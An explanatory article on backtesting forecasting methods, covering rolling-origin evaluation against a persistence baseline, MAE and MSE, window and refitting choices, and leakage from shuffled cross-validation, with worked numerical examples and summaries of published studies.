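# Backtesting forecasts with rolling origins and a persistence baseline

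## Forecast origins, horizons and errors

Backtesting measures how well a forecasting method would have done in the past. The analyst picks a past date, runs the method using only data up to that date, and compares its forecasts with what happened. A rolling-origin backtest repeats this from many successive dates.

A backtest shows how large a method's forecast errors would have been and whether the method would have beaten a trivial forecast, such as repeating the last observed value. Armstrong (2001), in *Evaluating Forecasting Methods*, similarly recommended testing methods in the situations where people will use them and against reasonable alternatives. *Low-hanging fruit*, a chapter of the textbook *Demand Forecasting for Executives and Professionals*, cites a 2014 finding by S. Morlidge that half the forecasts across several businesses were no better than assuming no change from the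 last value.

### The origin, the horizon and the lead

A time series is a sequence of values in order of time, usually at equal intervals, such as weekly sales, quarterly earnings or daily temperatures. A pollster can shuffle the answers to an opinion survey without losing information, but the order of a time series matters because neighbouring values depend on one another. MathWorks' *Stochastic Process Characteristics* therefore warns against treating the values as a random sample of independent observations.

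An invented bicycle shop sold 120, 126, 123 and 130 bicycles in January, February, March and April 2025, and at the end of April its owner wants forecasts for May, June and July. April 2025 is the forecast origin, the date of the last observation that the forecasts may use. The horizon, $H$, is how many steps ahead the forecasts reach, here three months. Each step within the horizon is a lead, $h$, so May is lead 1 and July is lead 3. The value at the origin $t$ is $y_t$, and $\hat{y}_{t+h}$ is the forecast made at $t$ for $h$ steps later.

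The meaning of "horizon" varies between sources. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir, 2022) uses the word for $h$ itself. A reader who sees "12-month horizon" should therefore check whether the forecaster predicted each of the next twelve months or only the twelfth.

Forecasting at near and distant leads can be quite different problems. Hewamalage and colleagues point out that recent ups and downs may dominate a forecast one step ahead but be irrelevant 400 steps ahead, where long-run growth and the time of year may matter most. A method that does well at one lead may do badly at another, and averaging the errors over the whole horizon can hide this.

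The forecast error is the actual value minus the forecast:

$$e_{t+h} = y_{t+h} - \hat{y}_{t+h}$$

If the owner forecasts 129 bicycles for May and sells 134, the error is 134 − 129 = 5. A positive error means that the forecast was too low. Some forecasters subtract the other way round, as in the textbook's chapter on *Error measures*, so a positive error means that the forecast was too high. The choice doesn't affect either of the accuracy measures defined below, because both remove the sign.

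### Why a close fit to the past is poor evidence

Most forecasting models have parameters, numbers that the analyst or the software adjusts until the model's output lies close to the known data. This adjustment is called fitting, and the remaining gaps between the output and the data are called residuals. Small residuals do not guarantee small forecast errors.

A cubic curve has four adjustable numbers and the bicycle shop has four months of data, so a cubic can pass exactly through all four points, with residuals of zero. Extending that curve gives forecasts of 166 bicycles for May, 250 for June and 401 for July. Suppose the shop then sells 134, 128 and 139. The forecasts are too high because the curve fitted all the random variation from January to April, and extending it magnified that variation.

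*Evaluating forecast accuracy*, a section of Hyndman and Athanasopoulos's textbook *Forecasting: Principles and Practice*, says that a model should be judged on new data that was not used to fit it. Analysts commonly split the series in two, estimate the parameters on the earlier part (the training data) and measure the errors on the later part (the test data). The chapter on *Forecasting competitions* gives an example with three years of demand figures, where the organiser might hand out two years and keep the third for evaluation. The same chapter adds that a forecast should use only information available in the period when it is prepared. A backtest that breaks this rule has leakage, and its errors will usually look smaller than they should.

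The training months have to come before the test months. If the analyst chose test months at random, the model could train on June and then predict May, which is closer to filling a gap than to forecasting.

Real models rarely go as wrong as the cubic, but greater flexibility has often failed to improve accuracy. *Statistical and Machine Learning forecasting methods* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2018) compared popular machine-learning methods with eight traditional statistical ones on 1,045 monthly series, testing them on data from after the fitting period. The machine-learning methods were less accurate on both error measures and at every horizon examined, and they needed far more computation. That ranking is now out of date. By 2022 Hewamalage and colleagues considered such methods quite competitive, provided that they have very large numbers of series to learn from and that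 the analyst avoids the usual pitfalls.

### Persistence and two measures of error

The persistence forecast repeats the last observed value at every lead:

$$\hat{y}_{t+h} = y_t \qquad \text{for } h = 1, \dots, H$$

Forecasters also call the persistence forecast the naive, no-change or random-walk forecast. It has no parameters to fit. For the bicycle shop, it gives 130 for each of May, June and July. The table compares it with the forecasts of an imaginary model.

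| Month (lead) | Actual sales | Persistence | Error | Model | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 (1) | 134 | 130 | 4 | 129 | 5 |
| June 2025 (2) | 128 | 130 | −2 | 133 | −5 |
| July 2025 (3) | 139 | 130 | 9 | 133 | 6 |

To compare the two columns of errors one needs a single number for each. A plain average will not do, because errors of 2 and −2 cancel to zero. (The plain average does have a use: it reveals bias, a tendency to forecast too high or too low.) The mean absolute error, MAE, drops the signs before averaging, and the mean squared error, MSE, squares each error first. For $n$ errors $e_1, \dots, e_n$:

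$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |e_i| \qquad\qquad \text{MSE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e_i^2$$

Persistence has a slightly lower MAE than the model, at (4 + 2 + 9)/3 = 5 bicycles compared with (5 + 5 + 6)/3, or about 5.3. The model has the lower mean squared error, at 86/3, or about 28.7, compared with 101/3, or about 33.7, for persistence. The ranking reverses because persistence's July error of 9 contributes 81 of the 101 when squared.

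One unusual month can have this effect in a longer record too. *Error measures* gives an example with ten months in which demand alternates between 10 and 12. A flat forecast of 11 is always wrong by 1, so a zigzag forecast that is always half a unit below the actual value has both the lower MAE and the lower MSE. If one actual value changes from 10 to 20 and the forecasts stay the same, the flat forecast's MAE rises from 1 to 1.8 and its MSE from 1 to 9. The zigzag's MAE rises from 0.5 to 1.5 and its MSE from 0.25 to 11.25. The zigzag still has the lower MAE, but the flat forecast now has the lower MSE. An analyst may well want a measure that one spike can dominate if a missed spike would empty the warehouse, but not if the 20 was a typing error.

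MAE is in the same units as the series, in this case bicycles. MSE is in squared bicycles, which are hard to interpret, so analysts often take its square root and report the root mean squared error (RMSE). None of the three allows a fair comparison between a shop that sells a hundred bicycles a month and a chain that sells ten thousand. Percentage measures such as SMAPE are meant to address this.

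Three errors from one origin are too few to choose between the model and persistence, because a bad method and bad luck can produce the same three errors. The usual way to collect more is to repeat the test from many origins.

### The median for MAE, the mean for squared error

The two measures disagree for a more basic reason than outliers. The median, or middle value, minimizes expected absolute error, while the mean minimizes expected squared error. Suppose weekly demand for a spare part is equally likely to be 1, 2, 3, 4 or 20, so the median is 3 and the mean is 6. Always forecasting 3 gives an expected absolute error of 4.2, against 5.6 for always forecasting 6. But the expected squared error is 59 for the forecast of 3 and only 50 for the forecast of 6.

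The median minimises the expected absolute error, and the reason takes only a little arithmetic. Raise a forecast by a small amount. The error grows by that amount for every outcome below the forecast and shrinks by the same amount for every outcome above it. As long as more than half of the probability lies above, raising the forecast helps, and the gain stops at the point with half on either side. For squared error, the expected value splits into two parts. If $Y$ is the uncertain outcome and $x$ the forecast,

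$$E\left[(Y - x)^2\right] = \text{Var}(Y) + \left(E[Y] - x\right)^2$$

The forecaster has no control over the variance, $\text{Var}(Y)$, which is 50 for the spare part. The other term is zero when the forecast equals the mean, $E[Y]$. Forecasting 3 instead of 6 adds (6 − 3)² = 9, bringing the expected squared error to 59.

The mean and the median coincide when outcomes spread evenly around their centre, but the difference between them can matter a great deal when the data are lopsided. In *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, Gneiting (2009) simulated 100,000 daily values of a volatile asset, most of them small, with occasional large spikes. One forecaster, the "statistician", had full knowledge of the process and issued the true mean for each day. Another, the "pessimist", issued 0.05 every day. The statistician had the lower squared error, 5.07 against 7.61, but the pessimist had the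 lower absolute error, 0.96 against 0.97. A forecaster with the statistician's knowledge who issued each day's median, a little under half the mean, had an absolute error of 0.86. Gneiting concluded that whoever commissions a forecast should either announce the error measure beforehand or ask for a specific quantity, such as the mean, and score it with a measure that suits it.

If a shop sells an item 0.3 times a week on average and sales follow a Poisson distribution, most weeks have no sale. The median is then zero, so always forecasting zero gives the lowest expected MAE. *Error measures* makes this point and warns against using MAE to choose a method for such slow-selling items, because a constant forecast of zero is useless for stocking shelves.

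The same property can bias comparisons between models. Hewamalage and colleagues criticise studies that rank methods by MAE after fitting the proposed method to minimise absolute errors and its rivals to minimise squared errors. They also cite Koutsandreas and colleagues (2021), who found that a mismatch between the fitting measure and the final measure made no significant difference to accuracy. The criticism and the finding can both be right, because the size of the effect depends on how skewed the data are. Fitting every model in the same way avoids the problem.

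A comparison with a naive forecast needs the same care. *Forecasting Based on Surveillance Data* (2018), a work on infectious-disease counts, reports the surprising result that one of its naive methods beat the model-based forecasts on absolute error one step ahead. The models may have added nothing at that horizon. But if their forecasts were means and the counts were skewed, part of the gap could come from the choice of measure, because absolute error favors forecasts of the median.

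### Trend, seasonality and the random walk

How well persistence does depends on the kind of series, and five terms describe most of what matters.

Autocorrelation is the correlation between a series and a copy of itself shifted by one or more steps. When a monthly series has strong positive autocorrelation at one step, a high month tends to follow a high month, so the last value helps predict the next.

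A trend is a sustained, predictable rise or fall in the level of a series. A persistence forecast lags behind a trend, and its error grows with the lead. If sales rise by five a month, the forecast will be about five too low at lead 1 and fifteen too low at lead 3.

Seasonality is a pattern that repeats over a fixed cycle, such as ice-cream sales over the year or supermarket sales over the week. Booms and recessions are not seasonal, because their length varies. January's ice-cream sales are a poor forecast for July, so for seasonal series forecasters often use the seasonal naive forecast, which repeats the value from the same point in the previous cycle.

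A series is stationary if its statistical properties, such as its average and spread, do not change over time. A series with a trend or a seasonal pattern is not stationary, so a model trained on one stretch of it may have to forecast quite different values in the next.

A random walk is a series in which each value equals the previous one plus an unpredictable change that averages zero:

$$y_{t+1} = y_t + \varepsilon_{t+1}$$

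Here $\varepsilon_{t+1}$ is the change. A random walk is not stationary either, since it has no fixed level to return to and its possible values spread further apart over time. Apparent trends and turning points in its past don't help to predict the next change, and no forecast has a lower expected squared error than the last value.

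## How a rolling-origin backtest is run

The bicycle shop got only three errors per method from its single origin. A rolling-origin backtest gets many more out of the same history by treating one past date after another as the present. Before starting, the analyst chooses a horizon $H$, a first origin $t_0$ and a step $s$, the number of periods between one origin and the next. The procedure then runs as follows:

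1. Fit the method on the data up to the origin.
2. Forecast every lead from 1 to $H$.
3. Subtract each forecast from the actual value and store the error with its origin and its lead.
4. Move the origin forward by $s$ periods and fit again, now with the values that have become available.
5. Stop when fewer than $H$ values remain after the origin.
6. Average the absolute or squared errors, at each lead and over all leads together.

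For a series of $T$ observations, the number of origins is

$$K = \left\lfloor \frac{T - H - t_0}{s} \right\rfloor + 1$$

where the half-brackets mean rounding down. The last possible origin is $T - H$, because after any later one the series ends before the furthest forecast. Each origin gives $H$ errors, so the backtest gives $K \times H$ errors for each series.

The documentation for *greybox*, an R forecasting package by Yves Sagaert and Ivan Svetunkov, has an example with 25 observations and a horizon of three. Starting at observation 15 and moving the origin forward one period at a time gives (25 − 3 − 15) + 1 = 8 origins, the last at observation 22. With three forecasts from each origin, the backtest produces 24 errors.

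The documentation also shows a variant for short series, in which the horizon shrinks near the end. The eight origins run from observation 17 to observation 24, but origin 23 has room for only two forecasts and origin 24 for only one. This gives eight errors at lead 1, seven at lead 2 and six at lead 3. The method has more data for its first fit, and the test reaches the newest observations. But the leads no longer share the same origins, so if the last few periods are calm, lead 1 will look easier to forecast than it is.

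An early first origin gives more errors to average, but it leaves the method little data to learn from, so the first errors may reflect a lack of data that is no longer a problem. With seasonal data, the test should also span at least a full year. *On the retraining frequency of global forecasting models* (Zanotti, 2025) used a complete test year so that the result would not depend on a single season.

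A step of one period uses every available origin. A longer step saves computing time, and with a step equal to the horizon, the method forecasts each date exactly once. If the step is shorter than the horizon, the forecasts overlap, which makes their errors correlated.

Data scientists often call the procedure time-series cross-validation or walk-forward validation. Economists call it pseudo-out-of-sample forecasting, "pseudo" because the outcomes are already known. Hewamalage and colleagues also list "prequential evaluation", from "predictive" and "sequential". The term "cross-validation" can mislead, because ordinary cross-validation splits the data at random.

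### An example with eight values

Take the series 10, 12, 11, 13, 15, 14, 16, 18, with origins at observations 4, 5 and 6 and a horizon of 2. The example compares persistence with the drift forecast, which starts from the last value and adds the average change so far for each step ahead:

$$\hat{y}_{t+h} = y_t + h \cdot \frac{y_t - y_1}{t - 1}$$

The average change depends only on the first and last values and the number of changes, because the changes add up to the difference between those two values. At origin 4 the changes are 2, −1 and 2, so their average is (13 − 10)/3 = 1. Refitting gives (15 − 10)/4 = 1.25 at origin 5 and (14 − 10)/5 = 0.8 at origin 6.

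| Origin | Lead | Actual | Persistence | Absolute error | Drift | Absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 15 | 13 | 2 | 14 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 14 | 13 | 1 | 15 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 14 | 15 | 1 | 16.25 | 2.25 |
| 5 | 2 | 16 | 15 | 1 | 17.5 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 1 | 16 | 14 | 2 | 14.8 | 1.2 |
| 6 | 2 | 18 | 14 | 4 | 15.6 | 2.4 |

The absolute errors of persistence add up to 11, so its MAE is 11/6, or 1.83. The absolute errors of drift add up to 9.35, giving a lower MAE of 1.56, so drift is more accurate in this backtest.

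An analyst who had tested only from origin 5 would have concluded that persistence was the better method, since its MAE there is 1.00 and drift's is 1.88. Observation 5 was a peak just before a dip, and the drift forecast started from that peak and also projected the steeper slope it had produced. Drift has the lower MAE from the other two origins, with 1.00 against 1.50 from origin 4 and 1.80 against 3.00 from origin 6.

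Six errors are still far too few to establish that drift is the better method. Also, the forecasts from origins 4 and 5 both cover observation 6, so an unexpected value there counts twice.

At lead 1, the MAE is 1.67 for persistence and 1.48 for drift. At lead 2, it is 2.00 for persistence and 1.63 for drift. Drift's advantage doubles from 0.18 to 0.37, as one would expect if the series is rising. The pooled figures don't show this change.

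### Why forecasters test from many origins

Armstrong and Grohman (1972), in *A Comparative Study of Methods for Long-Range Market Forecasting*, used rolling origins to compare three ways of forecasting air travel within the United States: judgemental forecasts by Federal Aviation Administration experts, an extension of the growth rate of the latest ten years, and an econometric equation linking travel to fares, income, speed and safety. They took 1962 as their first origin and forecast every year from 1963 to 1968. They then added the data for 1963 and forecast 1964 to 1968, and continued until only 1968 was left to forecast.

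This gave 6 + 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 21 forecasts for each method, compared with six from the 1962 origin alone. The average percentage error was 5.8% for the econometric model, 19.3% for the constant growth rate and 28.1% for the experts.

Because the horizon shrank, those averages give more weight to short leads. Six of the 21 errors are for one year ahead, and only one is for six years ahead. Armstrong and Grohman therefore also compared the methods at each lead. The gap between the econometric model and the constant growth rate widened at longer leads, as they had predicted. However, the comparison at the longest lead depends entirely on each method's forecast of 1968 from 1962.

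Tashman (2000), in *Out-of-sample tests of forecasting accuracy*, wrote that researchers had paid attention to which series and error measures to use but had not formally analysed how to set up the test itself, which made their studies hard to replicate and compare. To make tests on a single series more efficient and reliable, he recommended using rolling origins, re-estimating the model's coefficients as the origin moves, and using more than one test period.

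A single origin gives only one error per lead, so using more origins yields more errors from the same data. In the *greybox* example, which has 25 observations, one origin gives three errors and eight origins give 24. Using several origins also makes the test more reliable because the results don't depend on the circumstances of one date. *Out of sample testing*, from the documentation of the commercial program Forecast Pro, calls a single-origin test a "snapshot" and warns that moving the origin to just before or after a dramatic event may completely change the results. The *greybox* documentation adds that a poor model can beat a more suitable one merely because of an outlier or a sudden shift in level.

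If all the origins fall within one economic boom, the backtest can't show how the method would do in a recession, however many errors it produces. This is a reason to use several test periods as well as many origins.

Errors are still worth reporting by lead, because the most accurate method can change with the horizon. *Forecasting Daily Household Electricity Demand in a Hot-Arid City* (Neupane, 2026) compared 24 forecasting set-ups on the consumption of 38 homes in Erbil, Iraq. One day ahead, the most accurate was Chronos-2, a large model pretrained on other time series, with an error 25.4 percent below that of the seasonal naive forecast. A combination of seven models had an error 24.6 percent below it. Over the whole 30 days, the combination was more accurate, with a reduction of 20.1 percent against 19.0 percent for Chronos-2. A network operator forecasting tomorrow's demand might choose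 a different method from one planning a month ahead, although the margins are only about one percentage point.

The pooled average is still useful because most users must choose one method, and the average for a single lead covers fewer errors and is noisier. But errors usually grow with the lead, so the longer leads have the most influence on the pooled average. A forecaster who acts mainly on next week's figure should give lead 1 the most weight.

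### Expanding and sliding windows

The analyst must also decide how far back the fitting data should reach at each origin. An expanding window keeps everything from the first observation to the origin. A sliding window has a fixed length, so the oldest observation drops out when a new one arrives. Economists often call these schemes "recursive" and "rolling". The name "rolling" can be confusing because a rolling-origin backtest can use either kind of window.

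The choice between an expanding and a sliding window depends on how the series changes over time. An expanding window makes sense when old data still resemble the future, because the estimates then become more precise at every origin. A sliding window makes sense when the behaviour of the series shifts, because data from before the shift would bias the estimates, although using fewer observations makes them noisier. Zanotti used an expanding window because most practitioners do and because some of his series were too short for a sliding one. Sometimes the choice depends on computing time. Neupane fitted one family of models to only the latest 730 days to keep the automatic model search manageable.

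The eight-value series shows how sensitive a result can be to the length of a sliding window. Suppose the drift forecast uses the average change over the last three or four observations instead of the whole history.

| Method | MAE over the three origins |
|---|---|
| Persistence | 1.83 |
| Drift, last three observations | 2.00 |
| Drift, last four observations | 1.33 |
| Drift, all observations so far | 1.56 |

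Most of the difference between the two sliding windows comes from origin 5. The last three observations there are 11, 13 and 15, which rise by 2 on average, so the forecasts are 17 and 19, each 3 too high. Including the previous observation, 12, lowers the average rise to 1 and the forecasts to 16 and 17, which are too high by 2 and 1. That one extra observation makes drift much better than persistence overall instead of worse. A researcher who tried every length and reported only the four-observation window would be presenting a lucky result as evidence that drift forecasts well.

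Rossi and Inoue (2012), in *Out-of-Sample Forecast Tests Robust to the Choice of Window Size*, studied this problem in exchange-rate research, where economic models are tested against a random walk, which is a persistence forecast. The studies they listed had fitted models to windows of 93, 120 or 216 months, or of 42, 45, 59 or 104 quarters. The windows ranged from under 8 years to 26 years, and most studies reported only one length.

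Rossi and Inoue warn that a researcher who picks one window arbitrarily may miss a model's forecasting ability if the model can forecast only in part of the sample. They also warn that if the researcher tries many windows and reports the best, a worthless model may appear to work, because ordinary significance tests don't account for the search.

Their remedy is to compute the test statistic for every window length in a wide range; they suggest 15 to 85 percent of the sample. The researcher then takes either the largest value or the average and compares it with a threshold that allows for the number of lengths tried. Taking the largest value is like searching for the best window, except that the threshold corrects for the search.

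When Rossi and Inoue applied the method to exchange-rate models, they found much stronger evidence of improvement over the random walk than tests with a single window gave. In several cases the improvement appeared at short windows. They suggested that this might be because the relationships behind exchange rates are unstable, so older data make the forecasts worse. They designed the procedure to test whether a model has forecasting ability at some window length, not to select a window for future forecasts.

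A longer window also leaves less test data. In a sample of 200 months, a window of 60 leaves up to 140 one-step forecasts to score, while a window of 150 leaves up to 50. A long window can therefore make a real advantage harder to detect even when it improves the forecasts. Comparing windows fairly requires scoring them all from the same origins, as in the table above. It is also safer to choose the length using data from before the test period and to report results for a few other lengths, so readers can see whether the conclusion depends on the choice.

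### Refitting a model and feeding it new data

When the origin moves forward, the analyst can use the new observations to refit the model, which estimates its parameters again, or keep the parameters fixed and update only the recent values from which the forecast starts.

Simple exponential smoothing makes the difference concrete. It forecasts with a running level, which it updates after each observation:

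$$\text{new level} = \alpha \times \text{new value} + (1 - \alpha) \times \text{old level}$$

Suppose that $\alpha$ is 0.5, the old level is 14 and the new value is 18. Feeding in the new value raises the level and the forecast to 16 but leaves $\alpha$ at 0.5. Refitting would also re-estimate $\alpha$ from the longer history. An analyst can also choose the form of the model again, for example by checking whether it now needs a trend or a seasonal term.

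Armstrong and Grohman gave their econometric model each new year's data but kept its parameters fixed. They said that updating the parameters would probably have brought only minor improvements. Tashman recommended recalculating the coefficients instead.

In the eight-value example, refitting increases the error. If the analyst estimates the average change once, at origin 4, and then updates only the latest value, the slope stays at 1 and the absolute errors are 1, 1, 2, 1, 1 and 2. The MAE is 1.33, compared with 1.56 for drift with refitting. The example is too small to support conclusions about forecasting in general, but it shows how refitting can fail to help, because the new estimates absorb random movements in the latest observations along with any real change.

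Spiliotis and Petropoulos (2024), in *On the update frequency of univariate forecasting models*, compared schedules for updating models on two large collections of monthly and daily series. The schedules ranged from choosing and estimating the model afresh at every review to never updating it. Intermediate schedules, such as re-estimating some parameters but keeping the same form of model, were at least as accurate as full updating and needed much less computation. The same held for popular machine-learning methods.

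Zanotti extended the question to global models, which learn one set of parameters from many series at once. He tested ten of them on daily Walmart sales from the M5 forecasting competition and on weekly sales from online sellers. After exclusions, the daily set had 28,298 series and the weekly set had 15,053. For both sets, the schedules ranged from retraining every week to training once and then forecasting a whole year. Under every schedule, new forecasts could still use the latest sales.

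Accuracy on the daily data barely changed with how often the models were retrained, and on the weekly data retraining less often improved it. Never retraining reduced accuracy by less than 5 percent on a squared-error measure for every model except CatBoost. Forecasts of the range of likely outcomes lost slightly more accuracy, up to 5 or 6 percent on the daily data, and Zanotti recommended retraining monthly for them.

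Computing time fell by roughly half when the models skipped every second retraining, by about 75 percent with monthly retraining and by about 90 percent with none. Zanotti estimated that a retailer of Walmart's size would see its computing bill for daily data drop from about $750,000 with weekly retraining to about $250,000 without any. The neural networks saved less time than the other models on the daily data, where their computing time levelled off at about half.

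Retraining unsurprisingly mattered little. Another month adds at most about 4 percent to a history of two years or more, and a global model also learns from thousands of other series, so its parameters can hardly change unless customers' behaviour does. Zanotti pointed out that demand in both data sets was stable, so his results give little guidance for a series that has just shifted suddenly.

Zanotti also looked for the best schedule for each series and arrived at three to four weeks for the daily data and eight to ten weeks for the weekly data. These figures deserve less weight than the averages because he used the test errors themselves to pick each series' best schedule from ten. If all ten were equally good, a schedule other than the most frequent one would still look best by chance for about nine series in ten.

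Some users care about stability as well as accuracy. They don't want the forecast for a given date to change sharply each time the origin moves. Such changes are a problem for a retailer that has already ordered its December stock, for example. *Analyzing the retraining frequency of global forecasting models* (2025) reports that global models often stayed both accurate and stable over a wide range of retraining schedules, and that the conflict between the two goals was much milder than for models fitted to one series at a time.

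A backtest should refit the model on the schedule that the forecaster intends to follow in real use. A company that will refit once a year learns little about its likely errors from a backtest that refits every week. If the company has not settled on a schedule, it can test two or three and see whether refitting more often reduces the errors enough to justify the extra work.

### Two recent designs

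Neupane's electricity benchmark is set up very differently from the retail example in *The Nixtlaverse* (Sprangers, Mergenthaler Canseco and colleagues, 2026), a paper by the makers of a family of open-source forecasting libraries. The retail example runs five methods on the full M5 data, from ten Walmart stores.

| Setting | Household electricity | Retail sales |
|---|---|---|
| Series | 38 homes | 30,490 combinations of product and store |
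| Origins | 48 | 3 |
| Horizon | 30 days | 28 days |
| Step | 7 days | 28 days |
| Forecasts per method | 54,720 | 2,561,160 |
| Different days in the test | 359 | 84 |
| Refitting | every fourth origin, once before the test, or not at all | at every origin |

The electricity record has 1,861 days for each home. Neupane reserved the last 359 days for testing and the 180 before those for tuning, and placed an origin every seventh day. The formula gives (1,861 − 30 − 1,502)/7 + 1 = 48 origins, and 48 origins × 30 leads × 38 homes make 54,720 forecasts. Before computing any score, the program checked that every method had forecast the same combinations of home, origin and lead. Without this check, a method that produces no forecasts for a few difficult homes can look better than one that forecasts them all.

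Neupane refitted the statistical and decision-tree models at every fourth origin (every 28 days) and updated the statistical models with new observations in between. He trained the neural networks once, before the test period. He gave the pre-trained models up to 512 days of each home's history at every origin, without training them on these homes. These schedules saved a lot of computing, but strictly, the backtest compares combinations of a model and a refitting schedule. Zanotti's findings suggest that the schedule made only a small difference, provided that household demand is about as stable as retail demand.

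Because the origin moves seven days at a time, all 48 origins fall on a Sunday. Lead 1 is therefore always a Monday and lead 5 always a Friday, so the one-day-ahead score covers only Mondays. This matters little in Erbil, where consumption on Fridays, the main day of the weekend, is only about 6 percent above average and the other days are even closer to it. For a supermarket with busy Saturdays, it could distort comparisons between leads. Moving the origin by six or eight days instead would spread each lead over all seven weekdays.

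Sprangers and colleagues set both the step and the horizon to 28 days, so their three test windows are consecutive and each day receives exactly one forecast per method. They refitted every model at each origin. Because 28 is a multiple of seven, each lead falls on the same weekday at all three origins.

The retail design produces about 47 times as many forecasts as the electricity design, but they cover only 84 days. Having thousands of products does not make up for the missing months, because holidays and bad weather affect many of them on the same day. The electricity design covers almost a full year, though in only one city. Some tests cover even less time. *Wind Speed Forecasting Using a Spatio-Temporal Hybrid Model* (Tshisikhawe, Sigauke and colleagues, 2026) tested wind forecasts for 19 South African stations from five origins with a ten-day horizon, so the test covered at most 50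 different days of weather.

Computing time helps explain why a design with so many series has so few origins. On the full retail data, Sprangers and colleagues needed 691 seconds to fit their statistical models once, about 30 seconds for a decision-tree model and 16 seconds for a neural network with a fixed training budget. Refitting the statistical models at three origins therefore takes about 35 minutes, and 48 origins would take more than nine hours at the same speed.

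Sprangers and colleagues also advise users to set the step and refitting policy explicitly in their code, because the defaults differ across their own libraries. An analyst who relies on the defaults may compare a model refitted at every origin with one fitted only once, without noticing.

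## How information from the future gets into a backtest

Ordinary $k$-fold cross-validation, the standard test in much of machine learning, ignores the order of the data. The analyst shuffles the observations and splits them into $k$ equal groups, called folds, often five or ten. For each fold, the analyst trains the model on the other folds and measures its errors on the one left out, then averages the results across all the folds. Every observation is used for both training and testing, which helps when data are scarce.

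With a time series, the shuffled training data include values from after the test dates. Take a random walk, where no forecast has a lower expected squared error than the last value. Suppose that $y_t$ falls in the test fold and that both its neighbours stay in the training data. A model that takes the date as an input can interpolate between them, and the midpoint misses by

$$y_t - \frac{y_{t-1} + y_{t+1}}{2} = \frac{\varepsilon_t - \varepsilon_{t+1}}{2}$$

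If the changes $\varepsilon$ are uncorrelated and have variance $\sigma^2$, this error has variance $\sigma^2/2$, while the one-step error of persistence has variance $\sigma^2$. Interpolation therefore appears to halve the mean squared error of the best possible forecast. This improvement is impossible in real use because $y_{t+1}$ is not yet known at the origin.

Hewamalage and colleagues also point out that random removal might put all the Sundays of a daily series in the test fold, so that the model never trains on a Sunday. They add that methods such as exponential smoothing, which work through a series in order, can't cope properly with the gaps that random removal leaves.

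### When shuffling is harmless

Bergmeir, Hyndman and Koo (2018), in *A note on the validity of cross-validation*, showed that k-fold cross-validation is still valid in one common case, when the model is purely autoregressive (it predicts each value only from a fixed number of preceding values) and its errors are uncorrelated.

To fit such a model, the analyst first cuts the series into rows. With two preceding values as inputs, the series 10, 12, 11, 13, 15, 14, 16, 18 gives six rows:

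| Inputs | Target |
|---|---|
| 10, 12 | 11 |
| 12, 11 | 13 |
| 11, 13 | 15 |
| 13, 15 | 14 |
| 15, 14 | 16 |
| 14, 16 | 18 |

The analyst then shuffles whole rows. If the fourth row is in the test fold, the model must predict 14 from 13 and 15, as it would have had to at the time. It can't interpolate, because the later value 16 is not among its inputs.

The training rows could still give the model an unfair advantage if their errors were correlated with the test row's error. This happens when the model is too simple, such as one that uses one preceding value when the series depends on two. Part of the pattern then stays in the errors, so neighbouring errors resemble one another and the cross-validated error can be too low. Bergmeir and colleagues point out that the errors are uncorrelated when the model includes a more appropriate one as a special case, which is very common with machine-learning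 methods. In their simulations and a real example, k-fold cross-validation compared favourably with testing on the last part of the series. Hewamalage and colleagues, including Bergmeir, add that the result covers only stationary series.

The condition on the errors is easy to check with a Ljung-Box test, which looks for autocorrelation in the residuals at many lags together. Caceres and Hyndman, in *k-fold Cross-Validation applied to an autoregressive model*, describe an R function that runs both the cross-validation and this test, and they advise against using the cross-validated errors if the test finds autocorrelation. Finding none is weaker evidence, because the test can easily miss autocorrelation in a short series, and people are most tempted to use k-fold cross-validation when the series is short.

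Lusompa (2025), in *A Note on the Finite Sample Bias in Time Series Cross-Validation*, objects that uncorrelated errors are not enough. Let the actual value be $y = \mu + \varepsilon$, where $\mu$ is its expected value given the past, and let $\tilde\mu$ be the prediction of a model fitted without that observation. The squared error is

$$(y - \tilde\mu)^2 = \varepsilon^2 + 2\varepsilon(\mu - \tilde\mu) + (\mu - \tilde\mu)^2$$

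The term $\varepsilon^2$ is the same for every model, and $(\mu - \tilde\mu)^2$ measures how far the model is from the truth. Cross-validation ranks models correctly on average if the middle term averages zero. But suppose the series follows $y_t = \rho y_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t$ and the analyst leaves out the row for date $t$. Later rows still contain $\varepsilon_t$, because it is part of $y_t$ and every later value. The estimate of $\rho$ therefore depends on $\varepsilon_t$, and the middle term generally does not average zero.

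The bias vanishes as the series grows, and it does not arise for the last observation, which has no later rows. Lusompa shows that cross-validation can favour the wrong model in a short series, but he does not estimate the size of the bias or show that it often leads to the wrong choice.

### Eleven ways to estimate a model's error

Cerqueira, Torgo and Mozetič (2019), in *Evaluating time series forecasting models*, compared eleven procedures for estimating a model's error. They set aside the last 30 percent of each series and applied the procedures to the first 70 percent. They then refitted the model on all of that first part, measured its error on the last part, and ranked the procedures by how close their estimates were to that error.

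Four of the procedures used cross-validation. One shuffled the data. Another, blocked cross-validation, kept each fold as an unbroken stretch of time, but a model could still be trained on later stretches and tested on earlier ones. The other two left out training data close to the test data. The remaining seven always trained the model on earlier data and tested it on later data. They included a single split, several schemes that moved forward through the series, and "repeated holdout", which picked ten origins at random, fitted the model on the stretch before each and tested it on the stretch after.

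The data were 62 real series, half of them stationary, and 3,000 simulated stationary series. For the final version, published in 2020, the team enlarged the real collection to 174 series, of which 97 were stationary. The two versions largely agree about non-stationary series and disagree about stationary ones:

| Real series | 62 series (2019) | 174 series (2020) |
|---|---|---|
| Stationary, closest estimates | Shuffled cross-validation | Blocked cross-validation |
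| Stationary, position of shuffled cross-validation | First | Among the worst |
| Non-stationary, closest estimates | Repeated holdout and the single split | Repeated holdout |
| Non-stationary, position of shuffled cross-validation | Among the worst | Last |

Shuffled cross-validation ranked first in a sample of only 31 series, but not in one three times as large. In both samples it also tended to underestimate errors, which is more dangerous than overestimating them for anyone relying on the forecasts. Repeated holdout did better than the single split in both groups of the larger sample, consistent with Tashman's advice to use several test periods. However, the ranks varied widely between series, and no procedure was best for all of them.

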